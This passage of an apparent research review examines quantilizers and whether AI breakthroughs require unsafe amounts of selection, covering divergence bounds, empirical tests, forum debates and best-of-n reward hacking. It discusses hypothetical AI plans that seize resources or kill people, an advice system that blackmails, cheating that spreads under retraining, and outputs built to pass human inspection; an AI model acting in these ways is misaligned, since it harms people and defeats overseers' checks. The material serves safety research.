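If K is 10 nats and e is one in a billion, the formula allows a probability of catastrophe of up to about 52%. This limit is close to the true worst case, because a system that returned a catastrophic output 51.6% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise would have a KL divergence of almost exactly 10 nats. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence keeps one part in 22,000, which limits the probability of catastrophe to about one in 45,000. Because the formula uses the logarithm of e, making catastrophes 1,000 times rarer lowers the formula's limit only from 52% to 39%.

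*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure. Chi-squared divergence averages the squared difference between the density ratio and 1 over the base distribution, so very large ratios count heavily. As an action's base probability δ shrinks, the highest probability a system can give that action falls only about as fast as 1/ln(1/δ) under a fixed KL limit, but it falls as √δ under a fixed chi-squared limit, which is much faster when δ is tiny.

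The difference is very large when the solution is a one-in-a-billion output. Suppose each kind of limit is just loose enough to allow a 50% chance of finding it. The table shows how rare catastrophic outputs would have to be for the limit alone to keep the probability of catastrophe at or below 1%.

| What the limit applies to | Highest tolerable harm probability e |
|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
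| Chi-squared divergence | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| KL divergence | About 10⁻⁴²² |

A KL limit loose enough to allow this breakthrough therefore provides practically no guarantee of its own. The system may still be safe, because selecting for correct proofs might never favour anything catastrophic, but that safety would come from the task and the proxy. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing AI systems from exploiting their rewards over several steps, similarly argues that when a system is kept close to a safe starting point, the measure of distance is unrelated to risk and hard to tune.

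### Tests of the guarantee

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simple computer tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score. In the first, a car had to climb out of a valley and reach a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the score rewarded it for leaning. The third was a pinball game in which players could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating.

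Human players provided 901 demonstrations for the car game, 3,835 for the hopper and 380 for pinball. Carey ranked these by the flawed score and trained each quantilizer to imitate only the top fraction. The results cover values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01, although the method description gives a range of 0.5 to 0.125. For comparison, Carey trained one system to imitate all the demonstrations and another to maximize the flawed score.

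In all three games, the maximizers exploited the score and did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers beat them. But only the hopper quantilizer with q at 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation, and the quantilizers in the other two games did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only game in which the theorem applied, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score. A lack of data may be one reason for the poor results, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. Even choosing the single best of 3,835 demonstrations amounts to only 12 bits of selection, far less than finding a one-in-a-billion solution requires.

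Cloete and colleagues later tested a guarantee based on the same density ratio. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal within a time limit without hitting a hazard. They started with a cautious controller and established from about 10,000 runs that it failed at most 0.9% of the time. They then let a faster controller choose the robot's movements, provided that no movement became more than α times as likely as under the cautious controller. Over a run of up to 21 steps, the guarantee limits the failure rate to 0.9% multiplied by α²¹.

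The compounding makes the guarantee useless by the time α reaches about 1.25, when the limit is 100%. At 1.12, the limit is about 10%, but the robot reached its goal only 2.1% faster than with the cautious controller. That setting makes any complete run at most about 11 times as likely, close to what a 0.1-quantilizer selecting among complete runs would allow.

The robot was much safer than the guarantee implied. Over the range of α in which the guaranteed limit on the failure rate rose to 100%, an upper estimate of the actual rate from 1,000 test runs stayed at about 2.5%. When Cloete and colleagues trained the fast controller under the restriction, the estimate stayed there even with α at 100. But when they used a controller that had learned to drive straight at the goal regardless of the hazard, failures became much more common as α rose. Whether a given α is safe therefore depends on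 the controller, and the limit can't be much lower if the guarantee has to cover both.

### The values people have proposed

MIRI uses 0.1 and 0.01 for q only to illustrate the arithmetic. In a 2019 forum post, Carey limited the use of quantilizers to tasks that require doing better than a human demonstrator by only a "small factor", but gave no number. Nobody appears to have defended a particular value of q for a real task. *Embedded Agency* leaves open both how to estimate a proxy's expected error and how to choose an acceptable level of risk.

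More recent papers don't specify a safe amount of optimization either. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that if designers constrain a system's capabilities enough, some proxy will improve on present performance, however little information they convey about what they want. The theorem shows that a safe level of optimization exists, but not where it is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know in advance where optimization turns harmful, so it calls for a principled limit on general-purpose AI.

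*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gets closer to a usable rule. It defines a "hacking threshold" for methods such as best-of-n, the amount of selection beyond which true reward stops improving, and develops ways to tune a system to stay near it. But this threshold concerns average quality, and the theory assumes that true reward has a fixed minimum and maximum, so a catastrophe that happened once in a billion runs would barely change the average.

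The threshold also differs from task to task. Russo gives an artificial example with 100 options. Ninety-nine have volatile payoffs that average 0.5, and the last reliably yields about 0.9. Someone who imitates only the choices whose payoff exceeds a fairly high cutoff will favour the reliable option. If the cutoff is too high, most of the remaining trials are lucky results from volatile options, and the selection does more harm than good.

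*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, doubts that quantilizers would be worthwhile at any setting. It argues that they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly, which significantly reduces performance. LessWrong's topic page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

In principle, someone who knew k, the average hidden loss in the base distribution, could use the guarantee to choose q. The best q is the one that makes the average score minus k/q as large as possible. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is √(2k), so the best q is 0.1 when the hidden loss averages 0.005, and 0.01 when it averages 0.00005.

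The answer is very different for a breakthrough, because a near miss is worth nothing. If a solution is worth 1 and every other output is worth 0, the average score is p/q for any q from p up to 1, so the guaranteed value is (p − k)/q. If k is smaller than p, this value rises as q falls, and the best choice is to select all the way down to q = p. If k is larger than p, the guaranteed value is negative at every setting, and it is better not to run the system. If a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a solution is good, and nothing else is hidden, then k is 100e, and the search is worthwhile only if there are more than 100 solutions for every catastrophic output. A moderate q such as 0.1 or 0.01 is the best choice only if solutions are that common.

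## The case that breakthroughs lie beyond any safe limit

The pessimistic answer combines claims that different writers have made about imitation, selection and difficult goals. Together they form an argument with three premises:

1. People have long wanted certain designs and have not produced them, so the base probability of such a design is tiny.
2. Finding anything so rare takes so much selection that the guarantee no longer rules out a catastrophe.
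3. Most plans that would succeed at so hard a goal are dangerous, so a system that selects for success also selects for danger.

The conclusion is that no value of q is both strong enough to find the design and weak enough to be safe.

Rarity alone doesn't put breakthroughs beyond a safe limit, because the guarantee depends on e/p, the number of catastrophic outputs for each solution. The case therefore also relies on the claim about dangerous plans, which doesn't have to be true of most plans. For someone who wants even odds of success and at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, the search is too risky if more than about one successful plan in 50 is dangerous. A proxy that measures only success can't screen these plans out, because they succeed.

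### What past failure proves

A record of failure is weak evidence that p is tiny. If N independent attempts have all failed, we can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/N. A thousand serious attempts would put p below about 0.3%, and it would take three billion to put it below one in a billion. Few designs have been tried nearly that often. The case for a very small p therefore has to rest on estimates of how many separate things must go right, and those are easy to exaggerate.

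Pessimists also point out that people overlook simple ideas. Yudkowsky's example is the ReLU, a very simple function that works much better in large neural networks than the more complicated one researchers had used for decades. This shows that an idea can be short and still be rare in human work. But if 3,000 researchers overlook an idea for 30 years before one of them finds it, its base probability is roughly one in 100,000 (17 bits) per researcher-year, far higher than one in a trillion. A design that needs many such ideas at once could be far rarer.

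### Jermyn's trade-off

Adam Jermyn applies the point about selection to language models in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. His quantilizer samples about 1/q answers from a model prompted to write as a good person, and returns the best. With one sample, the system does what a random good person would do. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base distribution. With many samples, it might write as a more capable biologist than any now alive, or as a living biologist having the best insight of their life. Both are further from the behaviour that anyone has reason to trust.

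The method also takes a lot of compute, because log₂(1/q) bits of selection require 1/q samples, and each further bit doubles that number. Jermyn suspects that developers would get more from training a bigger model for longer. He concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

Two replies to Jermyn's post suggest ways to reduce the work of selection. Developers could train a second model on the selected outputs, so that they only have to do the selection once. Or they could keep feeding a model its own outputs while asking for high-scoring ones, so that what it produces when asked for fairly good biology gradually improves. The gradual version did not reassure Jermyn, since there may be a continuous path from an average person to a very dangerous system. Ten rounds that each keep the top tenth amount to keeping one part in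 ten billion, which supports his caution.

Jermyn's trade-off between power and safety is correct for a single run, but it misleads someone who needs one breakthrough, because the limit on catastrophes per solution stays at e/p however far q falls towards p. He has a separate and more serious worry that very capable people are riskier to imitate than ordinary ones, and that the model may imitate something that isn't human at all. If so, the outputs that solve the problem are more dangerous than average, and the argument depends on its third premise.

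### The random plan

Rob Bensinger of MIRI defends that premise in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He considers a plan drawn at random from all those that could be written in some formal language, weighted by length, which in arguments of this kind means that shorter plans are likelier. The draw is limited only to plans that would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation, software that reproduces the workings of a human brain at high speed. He argues that pressing a button to carry out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

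Bensinger allows that some plans that succeed at something so hard are harmless, but he thinks the vast majority are not. One reason is that such a plan usually involves gaining knowledge and technology that could be used for many other dangerous things. Another is that a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and eliminates threats, since these steps help with almost any goal. People's bodies, food, water and air are all resources, and people are a threat because they might build a rival AI. He argues that the danger comes from the plan itself, so it doesn't depend on whether any AI is self-aware or has motives of its own.

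*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post by Raemon, presents a similar argument about plans to cure cancer, as a paraphrased conversation with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. Wentworth expects most workable plans to be hostile because pursuing power takes few bits to specify, while human values take a great many. If each extra bit halves a plan's probability, and the requirement to respect human values takes k bits to write down, then plans that meet it are 2ᵏ times rarer. If k were only 100, there would be about 10³⁰ dangerous plans for every safe one.

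Yudkowsky made related arguments in 2022 about tasks big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His deliberately exaggerated example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He argues that no system able to do such a thing is safe merely because it is weak, as a sponge is. It would have to work out things that people don't know, so people couldn't foresee everything its plan would do. It also couldn't practise on the real task, because people can't let it fail a million times at building nanotechnology.

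Yudkowsky's standard of safety is lenient. He would accept a system that completed such a task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Even so, if the system had to succeed every time, this standard would allow at most one catastrophic output for every two solutions. He thinks researchers won't solve the problem in time with current methods, though he doesn't think it is impossible in principle.

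### From random plans to human ones

A quantilizer draws from a human-like distribution, so the count of dangerous plans doesn't apply to it. In a distribution weighted by length, plans that spare people are rarer because that extra requirement makes them longer. But an engineer who proposes a programme of brain scanning doesn't need extra words to leave everyone alive, and a plan from such an engineer that included killing everyone would be unusual. These engineers would also seek resources, but mostly by applying for grants and hiring staff.

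The two distributions also differ in which outputs they make rare. Weighting by length makes a short trick that everyone has overlooked fairly probable and a long plan full of ordinary laboratory practice improbable. A human-like distribution does the opposite. So we can't use Bensinger's thought experiment to determine e/p for the distribution a quantilizer would use.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, raised a version of this objection in the discussion of Bensinger's post. He argued that any process that produces plans can be described as random sampling from some distribution, so calling it random is uninformative unless the distribution is specified. Pope saw no reason to think that sampling plans weighted by length describes neural network training, or describes it better than it describes human learning. Another commenter replied that the argument holds as long as the two differ, because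 an arbitrary distribution is unlikely to produce the kinds of plans that people produce. Pope answered that people also learn in different ways without all becoming enemies, and that training on human data makes networks somewhat more human-like. He thought the evidence slightly favoured similarity, but that its implications for safety were unclear.

Bensinger had anticipated part of this. He argues that training a system on human data doesn't make it "humans plus noise". A person can model clouds without being a cloud, and a system could likewise predict people in ways quite unlike human thought. If it became good enough at predicting them to invent whole-brain emulation, he would expect it to contain a complex and alien optimization process. He also concedes that neither random plans nor noisy humans are a particularly good approximation of machine-learned systems.

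For a quantilizer, how a model works inside matters less than the probabilities it assigns. If the model matched the human distribution exactly, its alien workings would not affect what the quantilizer draws. But nobody can check the match for outputs too rare to appear in the data, and the breakthrough is supposed to be among those outputs.

The rarer a breakthrough is in real human work, the more likely it is that a successful output came from a flaw in the model's imitation of people. As a rough example, suppose a model writes like a careful person except once in a billion outputs, when a flaw produces something else, and suppose one in ten of these flawed outputs achieves the goal. If careful people's plans succeed once in a million, only one success in 10,000 comes from a flaw. If their plans succeed once in a trillion, there are 100 successes from flaws for every human-like one.

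This is probably the best reason to think the pessimists' premises reinforce each other, but it depends on the strange outputs being very competent. If the flaws mostly produced nonsense, and one strange output in a billion succeeded, nearly all successes would be human in both cases. Yudkowsky has an argument for expecting competence. He thinks a system trained only to imitate human words can't become powerful unless it contains inner intelligences that figure out how people think, by which point, he says, it no longer really works as imitation. That may be true of a model able to invent whole-brain emulation, though it is hard to see how anyone could know this in advance.

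### The complaint about counting

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, objects to counting arguments in general. Proteins that work resemble one another. Those for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% similar, so evolution could reach one from the other by small changes. Creationists overlook this when they conclude that evolution could never have found a working protein because almost none of the possible ones work. Gyges thinks people who argue that AI will be catastrophic make the same mistake when they infer danger from the enormous number of possible minds. Developers start from human data and existing systems rather than drawing a mind at random.

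This objection applies both to the claim that breakthroughs are rare and to the claim that successful plans are dangerous. It succeeds against any estimate that treats a design as a set of independent lucky guesses, and against a simple comparison between the numbers of safe and dangerous plans. It is weaker against the way such arguments are used here, because a quantilizer does draw at random, though from a distribution that people have chosen.

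Bensinger also does more than count plans, considering only those that succeed and giving reasons why they would have dangerous steps in common. Gyges accepts that this is a claim about structure, but complains that its supporters don't look for other structure that might make successful plans safe. It is reasonable to ask them to look, but the protein example doesn't show whether such structure exists for whole-brain emulation.

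### Chess and the Riemann hypothesis

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had a more specific objection in the discussion of Raemon's post. He suggested replacing "cure cancer" throughout with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same form, but it is clearly wrong about chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing power. Ngo accepted the argument for taking over the galaxy, and asked why curing cancer belongs with the dangerous tasks. The previous year, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* had started from a similar observation, that AIs far less general than people expected had met several of the field's grand challenges.

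In one reply, Martin Randall imagined a system that looks for the plan most likely to beat the grandmaster. It might advise the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went, to hint that the player knows about an affair. Ngo agreed that a system with more freedom to act would do better, but said that a system can play very well without that freedom. Another commenter said chess programs are safe because they search only board positions, where programmers can specify exactly what counts as winning.

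This exchange shows that success at a hard goal isn't dangerous simply because the goal is hard. Chess is very hard for people, but a system that can only output chess moves cannot blackmail anyone. If the system can instead give advice in ordinary English, its possible outputs include blackmail, and scoring them by the chance of winning might rank blackmail near the top.

Ngo guessed that the argument would also fail for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. One commenter agreed that a safe system could probably solve it, because the problem is isolated from the real world.

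It is still unclear where danger begins for goals that require acting in the world. The same commenter suggested that it depends on both difficulty and contact with the world. Ngo asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times as much, and nobody gave a principled answer. He hoped that the first systems able to do groundbreaking science would be much worse at taking over the world. He thought machines might surpass people at intellectual work while being much less inclined to pursue goals, because evolution shaped people strongly towards pursuing them. If he is right, the premise could fail for a cancer cure and still hold for something harder.

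### Checking the plans

If most successful plans are dangerous, reading each one before using it may not be a sufficient safeguard. Raemon's dialogue argues that the reader may not be able to tell which plans are hostile, and may have to read an enormous number before reaching a good one. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that people could not check any output powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI.

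In *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, Jacob Steinhardt took a more hopeful view. He asked why it matters whether good plans are one in 100 (about 7 bits) or one in ten billion (about 33 bits). If people can recognize good answers, he argued, developers can usually train a system to find them. Oliver Habryka replied that if judging a plan took ten hours, finding the first good one would take about 100,000 years. That figure is correct if one plan in 100 million is good, but at one in ten billion the search would take about 11 million years.

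Steinhardt answered that people can learn from failures by comparing them. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like one, starting long before the robot succeeded. Habryka doubted that this works in general, since anyone can tell when a self-driving car has crashed, but that hasn't made it easy to build one that never crashes.

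Steinhardt is right that a search can succeed even when its target is rare, at least where people can tell a near miss from a complete failure. But his method trains a system hard against a model of human judgement, which is the kind of optimization that quantilizers are meant to avoid. He also thought 33 bits was far too optimistic, and estimated that a breakthrough would take between 1,000 and 100,000. Nobody could draw enough samples to get 1,000 bits of selection, so if he is right, people who train AI systems may still find breakthroughs, but anyone relying on a quantilizer has even less chance of finding one than the 33-bit figure implies.

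Errors in the check matter too. Another commenter considered a check that wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. If there are ten billion harmful plans for every good one, 10,000 harmful plans pass for each good one. Steinhardt suggested combining several checks. Two independent checks with this error rate would let through one harmful plan for every 100 good ones. But as the commenter pointed out, the checks may make the same mistakes, since a plan that fools one expert is more likely than average to fool the next.

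### Whether a breakthrough needs a rare output

In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen writes that he no longer believes a language model stays safe if developers adjust it only lightly, a view he once taught to people new to the field. He says his mistake was to think about present models rather than ones capable of useful superhuman research. He argues that a system that can overcome unforeseen obstacles must choose its actions based on where it expects them to lead, so it pursues goals in some sense, however lightly its developers trained it.

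Like Bensinger, Gillen looks only at successes and asks what they have in common. One commenter replied that a successful system must be able to pursue goals but doesn't need one fixed goal that it pursues everywhere. Gillen largely accepted the distinction but thought a system without a fixed goal would be unstable, because long research projects need lasting goals, and a system with lasting goals has a reason to remove whatever interferes with them.

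A different reply disputes the premise that a breakthrough takes strong selection. It suggests using AI systems at roughly human level and cites an estimate that many copies could do 1.8 million years' worth of work in 2.4 months. Each copy would build on the others' results, so no single output would have to be extraordinary. Gillen expected this to be about as useful as telling a group of recent trainees to spend a year solving alignment, and he expected that everyone would then want a smarter system.

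The reply is right that no single draw has to be very rare, because people made every past breakthrough out of individually human steps. But selection compounds across steps, so even a strict limit on each step can leave the whole project with almost no guarantee of safety.

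## The case that a better-chosen human-like distribution brings them within reach

The probability p of a breakthrough depends on which distribution is sampled, but the pessimistic case treats rarity as a property of the breakthrough itself. Suppose a company wants a catalyst that no chemist has managed to design. If the base distribution is whatever a randomly chosen adult would write down when asked for one, p might be one in a trillion. If it is what a leading specialist would produce with the right measurements, a good laboratory and a year to spend, p might be one in 1,000. Both distributions are human-like, but the specialist's needs far less selection. Past failure doesn't refute this, because the specialists who failed may have lacked the measurements or the time.

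### Supplied bits and remaining bits

Let p₀ be the base probability under the old distribution and p₁ the base probability under the new one. Then

log₂(1/p₀) = log₂(p₁/p₀) + log₂(1/p₁)

The left side is the number of bits needed under the old distribution. The first term on the right is the number the new distribution supplies, and the second is the number selection still has to supply. For the catalyst, the new distribution supplies 29.9 of the 39.9 bits, leaving 10.0 for selection. An even chance of success then takes 693 draws instead of 693 billion. A laboratory testing two candidates a day would need just under a year instead of about 950 million years.

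The supplied term can also be negative. If the specialists all share a false assumption that rules out the catalyst, a crowd of amateurs may have a higher p. Dividing the task into steps also changes p, because each step has its own base probability. Protein design and language models provide some evidence of how many bits real improvements supply.

### The cost of asking for an expert

The easiest way to get a specialist's distribution is to ask a language model for it. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers changing the prompt so that it describes a "good and extremely capable" person instead of just a good one. He expects a single draw to match the best human performance, but with higher odds of a bad outcome. The model might play a biologist whose very useful invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn points out that any way of making people more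 capable carries this risk.

We can put a ceiling on the extra risk. Let C be the event that an output comes from such an expert, and let c be the probability of C under the old distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output x, given C, is

D(x | C) = D(x) · P(C | x)/c

P(C | x) can't exceed 1, so conditioning makes no output more than 1/c times likelier. A quantilizer with q = c has the same ceiling, because it conditions on the output scoring in the top share q. To raise the catalyst's p a billionfold, C must have a probability of one in a billion or less. If the system then selects the remaining ten bits by score, an output can become a trillion times likelier than at the start. Measured from the old distribution, Taylor's guarantee is then as weak as it would be after selecting all 40 bits by score.

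Training can involve as much selection as filtering outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, study the common recipe that rewards a language model for high-scoring outputs and penalizes KL divergence from the original model. They show that the ideal result is the original distribution with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of a Bayesian update in which the reward is the evidence. Discarding unacceptable outputs and drawing again also samples from an updated distribution.

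With a reward of 1 for a working catalyst and 0 for anything else, a β of 0.048 would raise p from one in a trillion to about one in 1,000. A developer could then report that finding a working catalyst takes only ten bits of selection from the new model, but training against the same score would already have applied the other 30.

The effect on safety depends on who causes catastrophes. Conditioning changes the number of catastrophic outputs per solution as follows:

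e₁/p₁ = (e₀/p₀) × P(C | catastrophe)/P(C | solution)

Suppose e₀ is one in 100 trillion and every working catalyst comes from the experts. The table shows what Taylor's theorem guarantees for a quantilizer with a 50% chance of returning a solution.

| Starting distribution | p | e | q for even odds | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random adults | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 trillion | 2 in a trillion | 0.5% |
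| Experts, if they cause every catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.5% |
| Experts, if they are no more dangerous than anyone else | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 billion |

An expert is probably less likely than a random person to cause an accident by overlooking something obvious. But experts would cause almost all disasters that take skill, such as an engineered pandemic, and for those the prompt is no safer than selecting by score.

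Even so, the better distribution is much easier to test for safety. For even odds of success and at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance that a draw is catastrophic (e) can be at most 2% of the chance that it succeeds (p). Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 230 trillion harmless draws from random adults, but only about 230,000 from the experts. That is still far more draws than it would take to find the first success, but a company could at least pay people to read 230,000 proposals.

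The test works only if the readers can recognize a catastrophic proposal. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* explains that a generative model can return worlds that satisfy a condition, weighted by their probability under its prior. If, under that prior, superhuman chemistry is more likely to come from an advanced AI than from any person, a prompt for it will mostly produce imitations of an AI, perhaps one that aims to get its proposals past inspection.

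### Context from outside

A developer can instead give the model real information, such as laboratory measurements or a specialist's notes. The algebra is the same. A yes/no experiment whose two results were equally likely can at most double p, so it supplies at most one bit. Thirty well-chosen experiments like this could supply all 30 bits for the catalyst, and could in principle also double e 30 times.

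The difference is how often each context comes up. Experiments produce each result at its natural frequency, and some results lower the chance of harm while others raise it. An accurate imitation of the people who read the results still does harm with probability e, averaged over everything the experiments might have shown. Someone who writes the favourable results into a prompt without running the experiments gets that context every time, so the average probability of harm can rise to e/c.

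For this reason, the factor of 1/c doesn't apply to real context. A single draw from an accurate model given real notes is exactly as dangerous as a person who has the same notes. We also have better evidence about how dangerous that is, because specialists have long worked from real data. Real measurements also contain information about catalysts, while a model that is only told it has measurements must make them up.

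Some contexts are dangerous no matter who uses them. If the notes explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, e may be high even for real specialists. Trying many real contexts and keeping whichever leads to the highest score also adds selection. Choosing the best of 1,000 sets of notes can make an output 1,000 times more likely, which adds about ten bits. The hopeful answer is therefore most convincing when ordinary research supplies most of the bits and the system selects only lightly.

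### Targeted impact

Taylor also proposed "targeted-impact" quantilization as a way to get more benefit without a matching increase in risk. As MIRI describes it, designers specify a restricted domain in which the system must have a low impact, without requiring a low impact overall. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn says he could not follow the argument, because the condition Taylor reaches looked to him exactly like the one for an ordinary quantilizer. He asked readers to explain where the improvement came from.

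The same algorithm can have a better guarantee if we add an assumption about which part of an output can cause harm. Suppose each output consists of a catalyst design and an order for materials, and all the possible harm comes from the materials. Selection can then raise expected harm only by making harmful orders more likely. If good designs are equally common with every order, an ordinary quantilizer leaves the probabilities of the orders unchanged, and expected harm stays at the base level however small q is.

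If good designs are correlated with particular orders of materials, the designers would need a different algorithm. The system could draw an order as a person would, then pick the best of a billion designs that use those materials. This can make a complete output a billion times more likely without making any order more likely. Taylor may have had something else in mind, but this algorithm shows how low impact in one domain could be compatible with strong selection in another.

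This approach requires someone to know where the harm would come from, which the original guarantee doesn't. If the catalyst also made it easier to produce a nerve agent, the harm would come from the design, so limiting the choice of materials would not contain it.

### Raising the distribution by retraining

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022) describes in full the gradual retraining that one reply to Jermyn suggested. A model first learns from records of people doing a task, along with their scores. When asked for a high score, it imitates the people who got one, so it can't do much better than the best of them. It then attempts the task itself and also trains on those attempts and their scores. Marks prefers to keep asking for a fixed percentile of past scores, such as the 95th. The score at that percentile rises as the attempts improve, which makes the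 model a quantilizer with a moving base distribution.

The scores have to come from outside the model. Korbak pointed out in a comment that if the model also generated the scores, its updates would cancel out and it wouldn't change on average. *no model collapse*, a discussion of training on AI-generated material, describes people providing this outside judgement when they share good AI images and mock bad ones, since recognizing a good sample is easier than creating one. These judgements add information by selecting outputs, so they still count toward the amount of selection used.

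Marks hopes that new behaviour would spread slowly enough for people to stop anything bad. Suppose one of 10,000 attempts in the data gets an enormous score by cheating, and the other 499 attempts in the top 5% are honest. A model that faithfully imitates the top 5% will then cheat about once in 500 attempts.

A commenter thought the model might switch to cheating at once. If scores had always clustered around 100 and one attempt suddenly earned 10,000, a capable model might conclude that the top 5% of possible scores was far higher than it had thought, and aim for that. Marks replied that the model learns to behave like past attempts that reached a score, not to reach the score by any means. This is correct for the method as described, but it still leaves little time to catch cheating. If each round replaces all the data and cheating always ranks first, cheating becomes twenty times as common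 each round, rising from one in 10,000 attempts to one in 500, then one in 25, then four in five. Someone would have to notice it while there were 20 or 400 cheating attempts among 10,000.

As a safeguard, Marks suggests taking a fixed share of the data, such as half, from the original human records. If the percentile covers the combined data, this only halves the rate of spread, to a factor of ten per round. Stopping the spread would require human records to make up at least 95% of the data. But useful discoveries spread in the same way, so that share would also prevent the gradual improvement the method is meant to achieve.

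Testing between rounds only partly answers Jermyn's worry about gradual change. If people measure the probability of harm after each round, the next round can raise it to at most twenty times the measured value, whatever happened earlier. It takes about three million harmless attempts to be 95% confident that the probability is below one in a million. Marks also limits the method to tasks for which people can demonstrate a safe way of working, even an incompetent one. Tending a kitchen or running a company plausibly qualifies, but managing a smart power grid may not. The post proposes experiments to measure how quickly bad habits spread in simple games, but reports no results.

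### Where the variety comes from

A contributor to an AI alignment forum objected that a near-perfect model of one person gives almost no variation to select from, while a worse model's outputs vary mostly because of the model's flaws.

Suppose exactly one specialist in 1,000 would find the catalyst. A model with information only about the specialists as a group gives p as one in 1,000. A model with perfect information about each specialist would give a p of 1 for that one and 0 for the other 999, even though the specialists are the same. This lack of information is harmless, because every output the first model allows is one that some specialist would really produce. The objection is much more serious when missing information leads the model to give probability to things that no specialist would do.

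The contributor considered having the person act unpredictably on purpose, but didn't see how anyone could do that usefully. Someone else suggested abandoning human behaviour and giving more probability to actions with small side effects. This would provide variety without a model of a person, but its safety would depend on how well the designers had measured side effects.

A more promising reply was that people often fail to adopt a plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they considered and rejected it. The developers could therefore vary the person's circumstances and predict the response to each variation. They might list the options in a different order, make the room slightly colder, or suppose that the person had just thought of a random word. On this view, the method should work in most cases, though it can backfire. For example, changing the temperature is a bad way to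 vary someone's decision about wearing a jacket.

If the model predicts these responses correctly, every output is still something the person would do. But the number of variations limits how much selection is possible. A thousand random words can lead to at most a thousand different plans, which allows ten bits of selection. That would be enough to find the catalyst once a better distribution had supplied the other 30 bits, but only if one of the words would make the specialist think of it.

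## The case that the number of bits does not measure the danger

A third view is that the number of bits is a poor guide to danger, because the result depends on the test used to select outputs. In both the pessimistic case and the case for a better distribution, the danger is selection itself, and the disagreement is over how much of it a breakthrough needs.

Suppose a program draws a trillion attempts at a theorem and keeps the one a proof checker accepts. That is 40 bits of selection, and the result is a correct proof. Now suppose a company asks for plans to raise its reported profit. One plan in 100 is accounting fraud, and the frauds score highest. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1/32 of plans applies only five bits of selection, but it chooses a fraud 32% of the time.

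Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had a small language model answer primary-school maths problems and used each of four reward models to pick the best of 8,192 answers, which is 13 bits of selection. Compared with giving a single answer, accuracy was 5.6% lower with the smallest reward model and 13.1% higher with the largest.

Taylor's limit of e/q allows for the worst possible proxy, but the actual risk depends on which errors the proxy makes. If catastrophic outputs are equally common at every score, their probability stays at e however small q is.

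### What an imperfect check lets through

Let f be the chance that one draw from the base distribution passes a check without being a solution. If every solution passes, the check passes a share p + f of the base distribution, and the share of real solutions among the outputs that pass is

p/(p + f)

It is lower if the check also rejects some real solutions. Selecting harder with the same check can't raise it, because the check doesn't distinguish between outputs that pass. The table shows this for a solution with a base probability of one in a billion.

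| False passes per draw (f) | Average draws until something passes | Share of passing outputs that are solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 500 million | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | 999 million | 99.9% |

The worst check in the table produces a passing output 1,000 times sooner than the best one, so anyone who only counted passes would think its search was better. The number of bits still matters because it limits how often the check can be wrong. A passing output is more likely real than not only if f is smaller than p, so a solution that takes 30 bits to find needs a check that wrongly passes fewer than one in a billion draws.

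*Mining or Synthesis?* derives the same relationship from Bayes' theorem and notes that the number of samples does not appear in it. It also shows that a check becomes less trustworthy as problems get harder. Suppose a check wrongly passes one failure in 100. If half of all outputs are solutions, 99% of the outputs that pass are solutions. If one output in 1,000 is a solution, the figure drops to 9%, and if one in a billion is, it drops to one in ten million.

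Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests to select programs and a much larger hidden set to judge whether those programs were correct. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the ordinary tests but fail the hidden ones. As a result, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

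Stroebl and colleagues then counted each faulty program as a loss. Even if computing cost nothing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. If a faulty program does more harm than a correct one does good, the best number of attempts with a weak model can be zero. The faulty programs that passed were also less readable on average, so a second check of a different kind might have caught some.

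### Proofs, laboratory tests and strategies

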